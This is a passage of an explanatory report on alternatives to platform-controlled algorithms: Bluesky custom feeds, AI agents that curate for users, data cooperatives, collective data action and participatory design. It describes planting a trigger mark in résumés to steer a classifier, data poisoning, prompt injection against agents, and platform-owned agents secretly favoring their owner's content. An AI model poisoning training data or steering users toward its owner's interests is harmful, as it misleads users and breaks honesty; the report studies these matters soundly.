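Keller supports middleware but doubts that anyone has solved its privacy problem. A user can let a provider read their own posts, but their friends haven't agreed to share theirs. Fukuyama responds that providers shouldn't see friends' private posts. In a large set of Facebook data that Keller cites, the average user had 328 friends, only about 54 of whom posted publicly. A provider that saw only public posts would miss about five in six of that user's friends, while Facebook could include them all in its own ranking.

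Hogg and colleagues suggest running the provider's software on the platform's servers, so that the provider never receives the posts. The provider would also not have to copy the roughly 500 million items posted on X each day. But the platform would have to build and pay for something close to a cloud computing service for its competitors, which it is unlikely to do without a share of the revenue or a legal obligation. The European rules described earlier require large platforms to offer an alternative feed of their own, but don't require them to admit feeds from other providers.

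Judging content is expensive too. Facebook employs tens of thousands of moderators, and Keller doesn't expect small providers to match that. They could share basic facts, such as a translation of a viral Brazilian song, but a shared database might also spread the big platforms' opinions. The Internet Content Rating Association had earlier hoped that churches, charities and other groups would publish lists of sites to block or allow. The groups never did, because the work was hard and unpaid.

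Third-party providers may also rank badly because they don't know what people click on. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used…*, blame this lack of data for the slow spread of middleware. Platforms refuse to share their records of users' behavior, citing both competition and data-protection law.

The most common objection is that people would choose feeds that confirm what they already believe. Hogg and colleagues give the example of a feed for followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, who would see fact-checks only if they opted in. Hiding abuse from its target also does little good if everyone else can still see it. Fukuyama (2021) reports in his reply, *The Future of Platform Power*, that several critics expected middleware to make toxic content worse. Middleware could achieve his group's main aim of reducing the platforms'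 power over political speech and still have that effect.

Hogg and colleagues suggest measuring whether each provider's feed connects or divides people, then warning users about providers that score badly. Someone would have to choose the measure, which would bring back some of the central control that middleware was meant to remove.

### How a Bluesky feed reaches the screen

Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023, and they are the first large test of the idea. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, describe what happens when someone opens one:

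1. Bluesky looks up which outside server runs the feed. It sends the server a request with a token that identifies the user, and says how many posts it needs.
2. The server chooses the posts and their order. Bluesky sets no limits on this choice, so the list can include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.
3. The server sends back a ranked list of post identifiers, without the posts themselves.
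4. Bluesky fetches the text, pictures and like counts, leaves out posts that people have deleted or its moderators have removed, and displays the rest.

When the user scrolls far enough, Bluesky requests the next page. The server finds posts by reading a public stream of all activity on the network, including new posts, likes and follows.

This design avoids several of the objections. Bluesky posts are public, so the server doesn't need access to friends' private ones. Bluesky also stores the pictures and handles basic moderation, which saves the provider money. The server can choose from every public post, whereas the prototype with sliders for values could only reorder what X had already selected.

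The identifier in the first step creates a new privacy risk, because whoever runs the server can record when each person opens the feed and what they see. The design would also be hard to copy on Facebook, where most posts are private.

### Who builds the feeds, and who uses them

In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues collected data on 88,302 custom feeds made by 41,955 creators. These creators were about one in 800 Bluesky accounts, and the median creator had made one feed. The researchers also interviewed two developers of feed-building tools, in addition to the 24 creators mentioned earlier.

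Bluesky doesn't publish how many people view or pin a feed, so the researchers counted likes. About 44% of the feeds had none, and likes were spread very unequally among the rest.

| Likes | Share of feeds with at least one like |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 77.0% |
| 11–100 | 20.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.2% (121 feeds) |

The median feed in this group had 3 likes and the most popular had 50,757. All the feeds together had about 1.3 million likes. Even if each like came from a different account, only about 4% of active accounts would have liked a feed. The share of regular users who rely on custom feeds may be higher, because people can use a feed without liking it and many accounts are dormant. Greenwood and Garg report about 40 million users in October 2025, of whom a little over a million were active on a given day.

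Zhou and colleagues describe two kinds of feed creator. Some provide a useful stream of posts, which they often set up once and then leave alone. Others run something more like a club, where they welcome newcomers and settle disputes. One compared the role to that of a librarian, who makes sure that people don't yell and that they put the books back. Twenty of the 24 interviewees were the second kind, but the interviewees weren't typical creators, since ten had feeds with more than 1,000 likes, which puts them among the top 0.2%. In the full dataset, two-thirds of feeds contained no recent posts by their own creator, which suggests that most creators are closer to the first kind.

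All but one of the 24 relied on keywords, sometimes with a list of approved accounts. Twenty-one used outside tools instead of writing their own software. Earlier research found that one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. The researchers tried to classify the methods of all 88,302 feeds with a language model but couldn't get reliable results, so the evidence that keywords are the main method comes from the interviews and from studies of earlier data.

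A keyword feed ranks posts much more crudely than the algorithms it replaces. A carpentry feed that matches the word "chisel" includes both tutorials and arguments about chisels, with no way to favor either. It also shows everyone the same posts. Even these simple rules are hard for some creators to write. One admitted to not fully understanding their own filter and avoided changing it.

Outside providers need better data to rank well, and Bluesky can see clicks and views in its own Discover feed that they can't. In October 2025 it began telling feed developers when someone interacts with a post inside their feed. The creator of a personalized feed said this made "real recommendation work" possible. One of the tool developers disliked the change, because more organizations would now know what people do and might use the information for advertising. Providers can therefore close the gap in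 quality with Discover only by collecting some of the data that many people left other platforms to keep private.

Nearly all of this depends on unpaid work. One tool developer hosts thousands of feeds with donations from about 150 people and once received a $1,000 grant from Bluesky, but the donations no longer cover server costs. The creator of one of the largest news feeds lets advertisers fill about 2% of it. The ads brought in an estimated $2,000–$3,000 in a year, and the creator gives away roughly half of the money. Others objected to earning money from artwork that other people had posted. Keller's question about who would pay still has no good answer, although Bluesky has attracted volunteers.

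### A feed for research papers

Paper Skygest, a more ambitious provider, takes the posts from accounts a user follows and shows only those about academic papers, newest first. Sophie Greenwood and Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech launched it in March 2025. A post qualifies if it links to a journal or a site that hosts papers, or contains at least three keywords typical of a paper announcement.

The researchers built a prototype in less than two days, but it was slow and could serve only a few people at once. A version fit for the public took several months. Working out one person's feed often takes more than six seconds, so the software prepares all feeds in advance and refreshes them every 20 minutes. Amazon supports the project with free computing credits, which most hobbyists don't have.

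Without any advertising, the feed averaged 1,029 users a day and 1,614 a week over its first six months. About 810 people used it at least five days a week. These counts may be a little high, because Bluesky sometimes loads a feed before anyone looks at it. About half of those who completed the introductory visits hardly returned after the first week.

The server records which posts it showed to whom, so Greenwood and Garg could study questions that usually require a platform's help. People were four times as likely to like the post at the top of their feed as one that never rose above fifth place. The feed is chronological, so this isn't because the software put the most appealing posts first. But some people may have opened the feed to like a paper that a friend had just announced.

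They also compared what 796 people liked in the week before they first used the feed and the week after. On average, people liked about 0.5 more posts about research in the second week, and the share of their likes that went to research rose by 3.5 percentage points. A general increase in activity wouldn't explain the larger share, but a new interest in research might, since it could lead someone both to try the feed and to like more posts about research.

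An experiment could separate these explanations, and the operators can run one without Bluesky's permission. Their software can give different rankings to randomly chosen users, and it records what each user would have seen under the other rankings. By November 2025, some users were getting a version that included reposts. New users see a notice about the research on their first five visits and can opt out without losing the feed. Outside researchers could use the same method to test a setting over several months on people who chose the feed, which few studies of user controls have done.

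### An agent that reads for its user

The third party could be a personal AI agent that serves only one person. Lazar and colleagues argue that such an agent would need much less data than today's recommenders. A conventional system learns what a post is about partly from who clicks on it, so it needs millions of people's clicks. An agent built on a language model can read the post and ask its user what they want. It could also gather material from blogs, mailing lists and several social networks, so its user wouldn't have to visit each one.

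They describe four parts: a profile of the user's preferences that the user can inspect and correct, a record of what the agent has already shown, a way to find new material, and a model that chooses from it. They accept that it is hard to keep the cost down and to find material without a platform's data. An agent can't read half a billion posts a day, so it has to start with a search or a list of sources. A poor shortlist would limit it as much as it limits any other recommender. The agent also has to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to it inside a page.

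By 2026, agents could also compare products, book travel and pay. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Spotify, proposes three tests for what to delegate to them: whether people can state their preferences in advance, whether the agent can check the result, and how much a mistake would matter.

| Request | Can state it | Can check it | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
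|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder my usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Pick a family health insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Brief me on AI policy each morning | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Choose something to watch tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The insurance rating is odd because the same paper recommends human oversight when stakes are high. The low rating for entertainment may be right, but Spotify benefits if people keep choosing music in its app. The briefing is closest to a social media feed. An agent can check that every item is about AI policy, but its user can't easily tell what it left out, which may matter more than anything it included.

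### When a platform owns the agent

Suppose someone asks an agent for a tutorial. It finds one on an independent blog that scores 0.90 for how well it fits the request, and a video on a site run by the agent's owner that scores 0.80. If the owner has added 0.15 to the score of anything on its own site, the agent picks the video, 0.95 to 0.90. The user gets a decent tutorial and has no reason to complain. In a feed, they might have scrolled down and found the blog in second place, but an agent that gives only one answer doesn't show it.

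The user's written profile could be accurate in this example, because the company's bonus isn't part of it. Lazar and colleagues think agents built only inside platform companies would probably inherit those companies' incentives. A subscription could reduce the need for advertising, but the owner might still take commissions or favor its other products. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that sponsored placements lose their value when no human sees them, so sellers may try to influence the agent instead, through payments or misleading product data. They call for ways to disclose and audit such influence.

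An independent agent has fewer conflicts of interest, but platforms may deny it access. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), which calls such agents "Attention Guardians", predicts that the major platforms would stop them from browsing on a user's behalf. *Lecture II* (2024) adds that the platforms are the most likely to build such agents. Earlier disputes support the first prediction. Keller recalls that Facebook sued Power Ventures, which combined people's feeds from several networks, until the company closed. Twitter ended a shared blocking service by stopping people from exporting their blocklists.

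So the company best able to read a person's private feed also has the most to gain from steering them. Running an open model on the person's own device would partly help, because friends' posts wouldn't have to go to another company, but the platform could still refuse access. Outsiders could at least test for favoritism by giving the same requests to agents from several owners, asking independent judges which results fit best, and counting how often each agent passed over a better result for one that benefited its owner.

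### The work of choosing a provider

Paper Skygest's users pin the feed once and have no weights to set. A few months of work by its builders saves more than 1,600 people a week from searching for papers themselves. When people want something this specific, a provider removes most of the burden. They can also judge the feed easily, because they can see whether its posts are about papers.

But people can only choose a provider they know about, and Bluesky users who never hear about custom feeds stay with Bluesky's own feeds. Seven of the creators in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted Bluesky to do more to help people discover feeds. One complained that new users see the same top feeds as two years ago, all in English and often about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages explaining custom feeds to potential users.

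Hogg and colleagues warn that if most people don't look for a provider, the most successful providers may be those that spend the least to attract each user and build the most addictive features. As Zhou and colleagues finished their study, a personalized "For You" feed from an outside developer became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. This hints that many people who do choose a third party to rank their posts still want a feed that infers their tastes without being told.

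People who choose a feed also have to keep trusting whoever runs it. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that a creator could sell a feed without its users knowing. Publishing a feed's exact rules would expose such changes but would also help spammers, so Zhou and colleagues suggest showing examples of what the feed includes and leaves out. Bluesky could also notify users when a feed changes hands or its results change sharply.

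## Can people who pool their data change an algorithm?

People who want to use their data as leverage have to act together. They can set up an organization to hold their records and decide who uses them, or they can agree to change what each of them sends to the platform.

### How a data cooperative works

A data cooperative belongs to its members, who pool their data and decide together how to use it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2019 design by Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland, who modeled it on the credit union, a kind of bank that its customers own.

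Suppose 5,000 delivery drivers set up a data cooperative. Each buys a small share and gets one vote, however many trips they make. An app copies their trip and pay records into a shared store. When a city asks to use the records to study traffic, the members, or a board they elect, vote on whether to allow it and on what terms. Each driver then chooses whether to include their own records. If the city pays $60,000 and staff and servers cost $50,000, the members can reinvest the remaining $10,000 or split it for $2 each. They may gain more from comparing pay with one another.

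Large cooperatives struggle to check whether members contribute honest data. They also rarely have the computing power to do much with the data, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that they will last only if they can get that power.

People often use "data trust" and "data union" for similar organizations, but control works differently in each.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main job |
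|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members, by vote | Manage the pooled data for its members |
| Data trust | Trustees, who have a duty to the people they serve | Manage data on those people's behalf |
| Data union | Members, or leaders they choose | Bargain with the companies that use the data |

A data union doesn't have to store any data. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed data unions because they see clicks, ratings and posts as a kind of labor (Vincent, Li and colleagues, *Data Leverage*, 2020).

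The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, defines data cooperatives. Their members must be individuals whose data is involved, one-person businesses, or small and medium-sized companies. A cooperative's main aims must be to help members exercise their rights over data, to let them discuss which uses would serve them best, and to negotiate terms for them. The definition doesn't require platforms to negotiate, and it gives members no say in how platforms rank posts or set pay.

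On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would repeal the Act and move its rules into the Data Act with substantial changes, according to MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus*. The digital rights network EDRi complained in April 2026 that these changes had received far less scrutiny than the proposed changes to privacy and AI law. Governments were still revising the text on May 29, when the Council of the European Union circulated a compromise draft. The Act's definition remains in force until a new law replaces it.

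### What members have gained

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, gives patients control over who sees their records and gives researchers a way to ask for them, but it doesn't try to change another company's algorithm. Anyone with an account can let particular medical studies use selected records. Account holders can also join the cooperative, which gives them a share in running it. MIDATA was still active in March 2026, and SERO, a suicide-prevention app associated with it, won a Swiss health award for 2025.

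Driver's Seat, an American cooperative founded in 2019, came closer to the example of the delivery drivers. According to the DRK Foundation, its app collected data from ride-hail and delivery drivers and showed them how to earn more, and the cooperative sold data to local and state governments for planning and policy. It also had charitable funding, including from the Rockefeller Foundation and a Mozilla fund. Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data* explains that drivers needed the cooperative because companies such as Uber hold detailed records of every trip, while drivers have to plan their work from incomplete data. A driver who learns which hours pay best can earn more, but the company still sets the prices and assigns the trips.

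Worker Info Exchange has tried to use drivers' information to change the software. It is a non-profit campaign group rather than a cooperative, and its founder, James Farrar, won a UK Supreme Court ruling that Uber drivers should have workers' rights. The group helps drivers request their records from platforms, then pools the records and analyzes them. Its research with Oxford University indicates that many drivers have earned less per hour since Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model*. Drivers who share their records with a campaign may not be typical, and comparing earnings before and after a change can't show that the algorithm alone caused the fall. But drivers could hardly have made the comparison without pooling their records.

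In November 2025 the group demanded that Uber stop using the pay system, as ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025) reports. In September 2026 it filed a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, about 241,000 of them according to the Irish Examiner. According to MLex, the group alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates work by fully automated decisions and unlawfully used drivers' past data to train the algorithm, and Uber categorically rejects the allegations. Drivers aren't paying for the case because Innsworth Capital, a company that finances lawsuits, agreed to fund it, according to Litigation Finance Insider.

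If the drivers win, a court could make Uber change how it sets their pay. So far, none of these three organizations has changed a platform's objective. MIDATA's account holders gained control over access to their data, Driver's Seat gave drivers information, and Worker Info Exchange gathered evidence for a lawsuit.

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) collects 30 cases of people acting together on algorithms, mostly at work. It classifies eight as sharing information, including Driver's Seat and Worker Info Exchange. In 21 others, people coordinated their behavior to get a different result. In the remaining case, truck drivers did both.

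### Withholding, altering and redirecting data

People can also use their data to put pressure on a company. Vincent and colleagues describe three ways to do it, which they call data levers.

| Lever | Examples | Main difficulties | What a small group can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike: withholding or deleting data | Blocking trackers, no longer rating products | Strikers get worse recommendations themselves | Very little to a large platform |
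| Data poisoning: contributing misleading data | Clicking on every advertisement, giving false ratings | It is deceptive, may be illegal and can harm other users | Potentially a lot, until the company detects it |
| Conscious data contribution: giving data to a competitor | Moving photos or ratings to a rival service | People need to be able to export their data, which may reveal things about their friends | A lot for a small rival |

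Data strikes are weak and data contributions to a competitor are strong because each additional record usually improves a model less than the one before. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% of a system's users could, by contributing their data, bring a competitor to about 80% of its best possible performance. By the same logic, a company that loses 20% of its users' data still has plenty left.

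Deleting old data may not help either if the company keeps a model that has already learned from it. Regulators can order the company to delete the model too. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

Poisoning can have a larger effect. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which altering 3% of the training data, or even less than 1%, noticeably changed what a model did. But if the company finds the false data, it can delete that data, and the campaign becomes an ordinary data strike. Poisoning also affects people who never agreed to it. Someone who lies on a dating site to confuse its algorithm also wastes the time of the people it matches them with.

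Any of these levers could in principle force a platform to change its algorithm's objective. For example, a group could demand that a platform halve the weight it gives to comments, and threaten to give their data to a rival if it refused. The threat would work only if enough people took part, and even with better data, the rival might lack the money or users to compete.

### How many people it takes

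Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be to change what a model learns, even if the company never agrees to anything. They imagine a platform that trains a classifier, which is software that assigns labels such as "web developer" to résumés. A share α of the people agree on a strategy for changing their data, so the platform trains on a mixture:

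training data = α × the group's altered data + (1 − α) × everyone else's data

In the simplest strategy, each member adds an unusual mark to their résumé and also changes its label to the one the group wants. The group succeeds if the trained classifier gives that label to other résumés once someone adds the mark to them. Hardt and colleagues prove a minimum success rate:

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

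Here:

- ξ is the largest share of ordinary résumés that contain the mark already;
- Δ measures how strongly those résumés point to some other label, and is 1 at worst;
- ε measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one for its training data.

Suppose the platform has 100,000 résumés and 500 people join, so α is 0.005. The mark is a rare kind of dash that appears in one ordinary résumé in 2,000, so ξ is 0.0005. With the worst value of Δ and a perfect classifier:

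success ≥ 1 − (0.995 / 0.005) × 1 × 0.0005 = 0.90

About 50 people outside the group use the dash by chance. At worst, each of their résumés cancels out one of the group's 500, reducing the group's success by about 10%. If the dash were ten times as common, almost 500 ordinary résumés would contain it and the guarantee would fall to nearly zero. The group would then need about 4,800 members to guarantee 90% success. An imperfect classifier also weakens the guarantee. With ε at 0.05, the original 500 members would be guaranteed only 85% success.

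The researchers tested this with nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelance platform and a language model that predicted IT skills. They altered résumés by inserting a dash every 20 words. When they changed the labels as well as the text, they could reliably control the model's predictions with fewer than 125 altered résumés, less than 0.5% of the training data.

Real freelancers may not be able to choose the labels a platform trains on, so the researchers also tried adding the dash only to résumés that already had the target skill, without changing any labels. Adding it to about 10% of those résumés, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset, reliably got the skill onto the model's list of predictions, but not to the top. On a platform with a million résumés, 1% is 10,000 people, who would all have to know about the dash without the company knowing.

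The platform still trains the classifier to be as accurate as possible, so its objective hasn't changed. The group has changed an input, and the classifier has learned to treat a dash as a sign that someone can build websites. A group with a worse purpose could use the same method, and employers would have good reason to object to this group's use of it.

A fairer aim might be to stop a model from using something, such as a video's length. Hardt and colleagues call this erasing a signal. Each member leaves the video alone but changes its label to the one that would be most likely if nobody knew the length. The guarantee then depends on τ, the average effect of the length on the probabilities of the labels:

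success ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α) / α) × τ − ε / (1 − ε)

Even if τ is only 0.01, a group needs about 17% of all creators to guarantee 90% success against a perfect classifier. So the guarantee requires far more people to remove an existing pattern than to plant a meaningless one. Members also need to know which labels would be likely if video length were ignored, and nobody can work that out from their own videos. A data cooperative could estimate it from its members' pooled records.

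The platform's training method matters too. In the résumé experiments, a model trained for longer was easier to influence. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, found that a group's success depends heavily on the learning algorithm. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one person and adds random noise. A platform that adopts this method to protect people's privacy also makes it harder for them to influence the model together.

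### When several groups act at once

Suppose another 600 freelancers happen to choose the same dash to promote a different skill. A classifier that picks the most common label for résumés with the dash will pick the skill promoted by the 600, and the original 500 will have altered their résumés without getting the label they wanted. Groups can also interfere with each other less directly, because their data trains the same model.

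*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) ran the résumé experiment with two groups, each with its own target. In some cases, a group's success fell from almost 100% when it acted alone to about 25% when both groups acted. The researchers also simulated groups that gave films false ratings to raise or lower the films' rank in a recommender. In these simulations, a group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were.

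Later theory is meant to help groups anticipate such clashes. A group can calculate the guarantees in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) while knowing only part of the other groups' sizes and plans. Even that partial information may be hard to get, because a group that publishes its plan also reveals it to the platform.

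*Sync or Sink* (2025) shows that a group also loses power when its members make mistakes in coordinating. In the earlier example, if 200 of the 500 members forget to change their résumés, the guarantee drops from 90% to 83%.

### Drivers who decline low-paid orders

The best-documented test outside the laboratory involves DoorDash, an American food delivery company that offers drivers a set payment for each order. In 2019, two drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed that when a driver declined an order, DoorDash offered it to someone else for slightly more, such as an extra 25 cents. They asked drivers to decline anything under $7.

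This differs from the résumé case because the pay rise seems to follow a fixed rule rather than a pattern that a model learns from data. A small group therefore can't train the software to pay everyone more. It can only raise the pay for orders its members decline, and the extra money goes to whoever accepts them. Sigg and colleagues built a separate model for this situation.

In their simulations, an order starts at $4 and costs the driver $3.60 in fuel and other expenses, leaving 40 cents. At $7, it leaves $3.40. The software offers each order to a random idle driver and adds 25 cents after every refusal, so an order needs 12 refusals to reach $7. Non-members accept any price. For a single order and ten idle drivers, the model gives these average profits:

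| Members among the ten drivers | Average profit per member | Average profit per non-member |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 cents |
| Five | Almost nothing | 13 cents |
| Nine | 10 cents | $1.15 |
| Ten | 34 cents | – |

With five members, a non-member almost always takes the order before it reaches $7, so the members lose the 4 cents they would have averaged without the campaign. With nine members, everyone earns more than before, but the one driver who ignores the campaign gains by far the most. This is called free riding, or benefiting from a group's effort without contributing to it.

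The table exaggerates the advantage over a whole shift, because a driver who takes an order can't take another for half an hour. When there are no more drivers than the orders require, free riding disappears because each driver gets a new order as soon as they finish the last. In the model, members make $6.80 an hour after expenses and non-members make 80 cents.

Sigg and colleagues prove that the average driver gains from the campaign, whatever its size. But they assume that DoorDash keeps raising the price until somebody accepts and that no customer cancels in the meantime.

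There are usually more drivers than jobs. Sigg and colleagues cite a large Asian city with 200 to 650 ride-hail drivers for fewer than 75 jobs. They suggest that members work in shifts. Suppose 50 drivers, 40 of them members, are competing for enough work to keep 30 busy. If the members split into two shifts, only 20 of them work alongside the 10 non-members at any time, and declining jobs pays again. This would require people who have never met to agree on when each of them will work.

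The drivers also ran an informal test. Those who declined low-paid orders earned $21.15 an hour before expenses, 70% more than the $12.41 earned by those who accepted every order. The difference doesn't show that the campaign raised pay, because a driver who declines bad orders may earn more by waiting for better ones, even if nobody else declines any. A better test would compare what DoorDash paid for similar orders in towns where many drivers had joined and in similar towns where few had.

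In 2021, the campaign's online forum had 40,000 members, who said they had raised pay across the country, but BNN Bloomberg (2021) found no reliable way to measure the campaign's impact. DoorDash reported more than 6 million drivers the following year, so the forum's members were less than 1% of them, though they could still be a large share of the drivers in one town. In Marketplace's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay*, a researcher named Cameron said the strategy can work, particularly in very small areas such as the founders' own, the Lehigh Valley in Pennsylvania. This fits the model, in which members need a smaller majority when the software considers only a few nearby drivers for each order.

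### Free riders, retaliation and bystanders

Hardt and colleagues give a general condition for when joining is worthwhile. If membership costs c and non-members get a share γ of the benefit anyway, a person gains by joining only when:

success > c / (1 − γ)

Suppose full success is worth 1 to each member, and each gives up 0.1 to join. If non-members get 80% of the benefit, joining is worthwhile once the group's success passes 0.5. If they get 95%, success would have to pass 2, but the maximum is 1. A group can make joining more attractive by reserving some benefits for members, as a cooperative does when only members can see its pay comparisons. It could also spend money on recruiting until it is large enough for others to want to join. The benefit of the résumé mark is harder to reserve for members, because anyone who hears about it can add the dash after the members have done the work.

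A company can also make joining less worthwhile. It could send fewer orders to drivers who often decline, suspend accounts that submit false data, or change the rule that a campaign relies on. DoorDash wouldn't need to punish anyone if it could recruit enough new drivers. One person in a #DeclineNow group told the researchers that delivery companies keep bringing in people who "don't know any better" and accept the low offers. A company can retaliate more easily against a group that relies on a trick in the software than against one with a legal right to its data, because a software update can't remove that right.

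A campaign can harm people outside it. When Uber drivers log out together to create an artificial shortage, passengers pay higher fares. When drivers decline an order a dozen times, the customer may wait longer and the restaurant may have to remake the food. A freelancer who doesn't know about the dash could lose work to someone less qualified who does. Sigg and colleagues measure only what drivers earn, so a campaign that raises the average worker's earnings in their model could still leave customers and restaurants worse off.

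## What happens when affected people help design the algorithm?

Drivers who pool their records or decline low-paying orders put pressure on software that someone else designed. Participatory design involves affected people during the design itself, so they can help decide what the software should do. It grew out of Scandinavian projects in the 1960s and 1970s, where workers helped plan their jobs and the technology they would use. Researchers have since tried it on a food charity's deliveries, couriers' routes and the rules for chat assistants.

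### Models that vote on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, finds volunteers to drive surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to food pantries, shelters and other organizations. When researchers began working with it, dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations.

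For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm to recommend recipients for donated food. The main conflict was between need and distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighborhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers.

There were 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three employees of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six people from donor organizations. The design process had five steps:

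1. The researchers picked eight factors that people had mentioned in earlier interviews and that had reliable data, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organization's last donation.
2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation. Software then found the weights on the factors that best fit the person's answers, using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model.
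3. Those who continued wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor, and most then answered more questions to update the first model.
4. Fifteen people compared their two models, looked at cases where the models disagreed, and chose one to represent them. Ten chose the model learned from their answers and five chose their own rules.
5. For each donation, everyone's model ranked all the eligible organizations, and the software combined the rankings.

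On 50 new questions, the learned models predicted 83% of people's answers on average, and the written rules predicted 78%. One man still chose his rules, even though they predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. An employee favored organizations in poor areas when she wrote rules, but cared more about travel time when she compared cases. She chose the model based on the cases, which she thought reflected what mattered in practice. The method of asking affected her answers, as in the elicitation studies described earlier, but here she could see both results and choose between them.

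All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. The researchers averaged the participants' suggestions and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue employees | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

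One employee's model therefore counted about five times as much as a food pantry's. Participants reasoned that the employees understood the whole operation, and even donors themselves thought they should have the least say.

The software combined the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an organization no points for last place, one for second-to-last, and so on. Suppose a donation could go to a nearby pantry, a pantry in a poorer area or a large shelter. Employees and donors rank them in that order. Volunteers put the poorer area first and the nearby pantry second, while recipient organizations put the poorer area first and the shelter second. The scores are:

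nearby pantry = 46 × 2 + 24 × 0 + 19 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 133

pantry in the poorer area = 46 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 1 = 143

large shelter = 24 × 1 = 24

The pantry in the poorer area wins, although employees and donors have 57 of the 100 votes and prefer the nearby one. The dispatcher then sees the top twelve organizations and how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice. Nearly all the participants were glad that a person would still decide.

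The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the results with what dispatchers had done. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organizations that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
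| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, the algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more to poor areas without lengthening the drives. But the simulation included only some of the constraints dispatchers faced, such as opening hours and the kinds of food an organization accepted. The researchers also didn't compare the algorithm with one that experts had designed alone using the same eight factors. Dispatchers tended to favor organizations they had used recently, and almost any software would correct that, so participation may not account for all of the improvement.

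Every participant said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found the decisions hard themselves. One volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw how little weight its employees gave to poverty and access to food. The employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favor large organizations, and one learned that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed. The participants had chosen to take part, so other people might have been harder to win over.

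The researchers had built the tool into the charity's existing software by the time they published, but *WeBuildAI* describes putting it into use as the next step. The paper shows that people without programming experience can design such a system, but not that the charity adopted it or that it worked in daily use.

### Drivers and couriers as designers

The employees of 412 Food Rescue wanted help with a trade-off they found difficult, but ride-hail companies have less reason to invite drivers to redesign their pay. Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2022) therefore worked with drivers without involving a company for *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers*. They recruited 24 people online and through a national drivers' union, and held eight focus groups or individual sessions and four design sessions, each lasting 90 minutes.

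Drivers complained that platforms withheld information and used unfair, manipulative bonuses. They proposed that platforms share more information and set bonus terms jointly with drivers, and that software use drivers' records to give advice that considered their well-being. They also wanted a way to share data with one another. Their designs took the interests of customers and platforms into account, but the platforms didn't have to adopt the designs.

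Later projects built tools that workers could use without the platforms' consent. *Stakeholder-Centered AI Design* (2023) describes four charts of gig workers' own data and a prototype AI tool for planning their work. *FairFare* (2025) describes a tool built with a rideshare workers' organization. Pay data from the tool influenced the wording of a state transparency law. Like the Driver's Seat app, the planning tool and the law leave the company in charge of its pay rules.

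Workers who own their platform can change its algorithms' objectives. Señoritas Courier is a bicycle delivery cooperative in São Paulo whose members are all cis women or trans people. In 2023 it began developing its own platform with the technology center of Brazil's Homeless Workers' Movement and researchers from the University of Campinas. In *Development of a Bio-Inspired Routing Algorithm According to Values of Solidarity*, Gonçalves, Cruz and Attux (2026) describe how they designed the part that plans routes. They first used interviews and workshops to learn how members worked, then built a prototype and revised it with the members' feedback.

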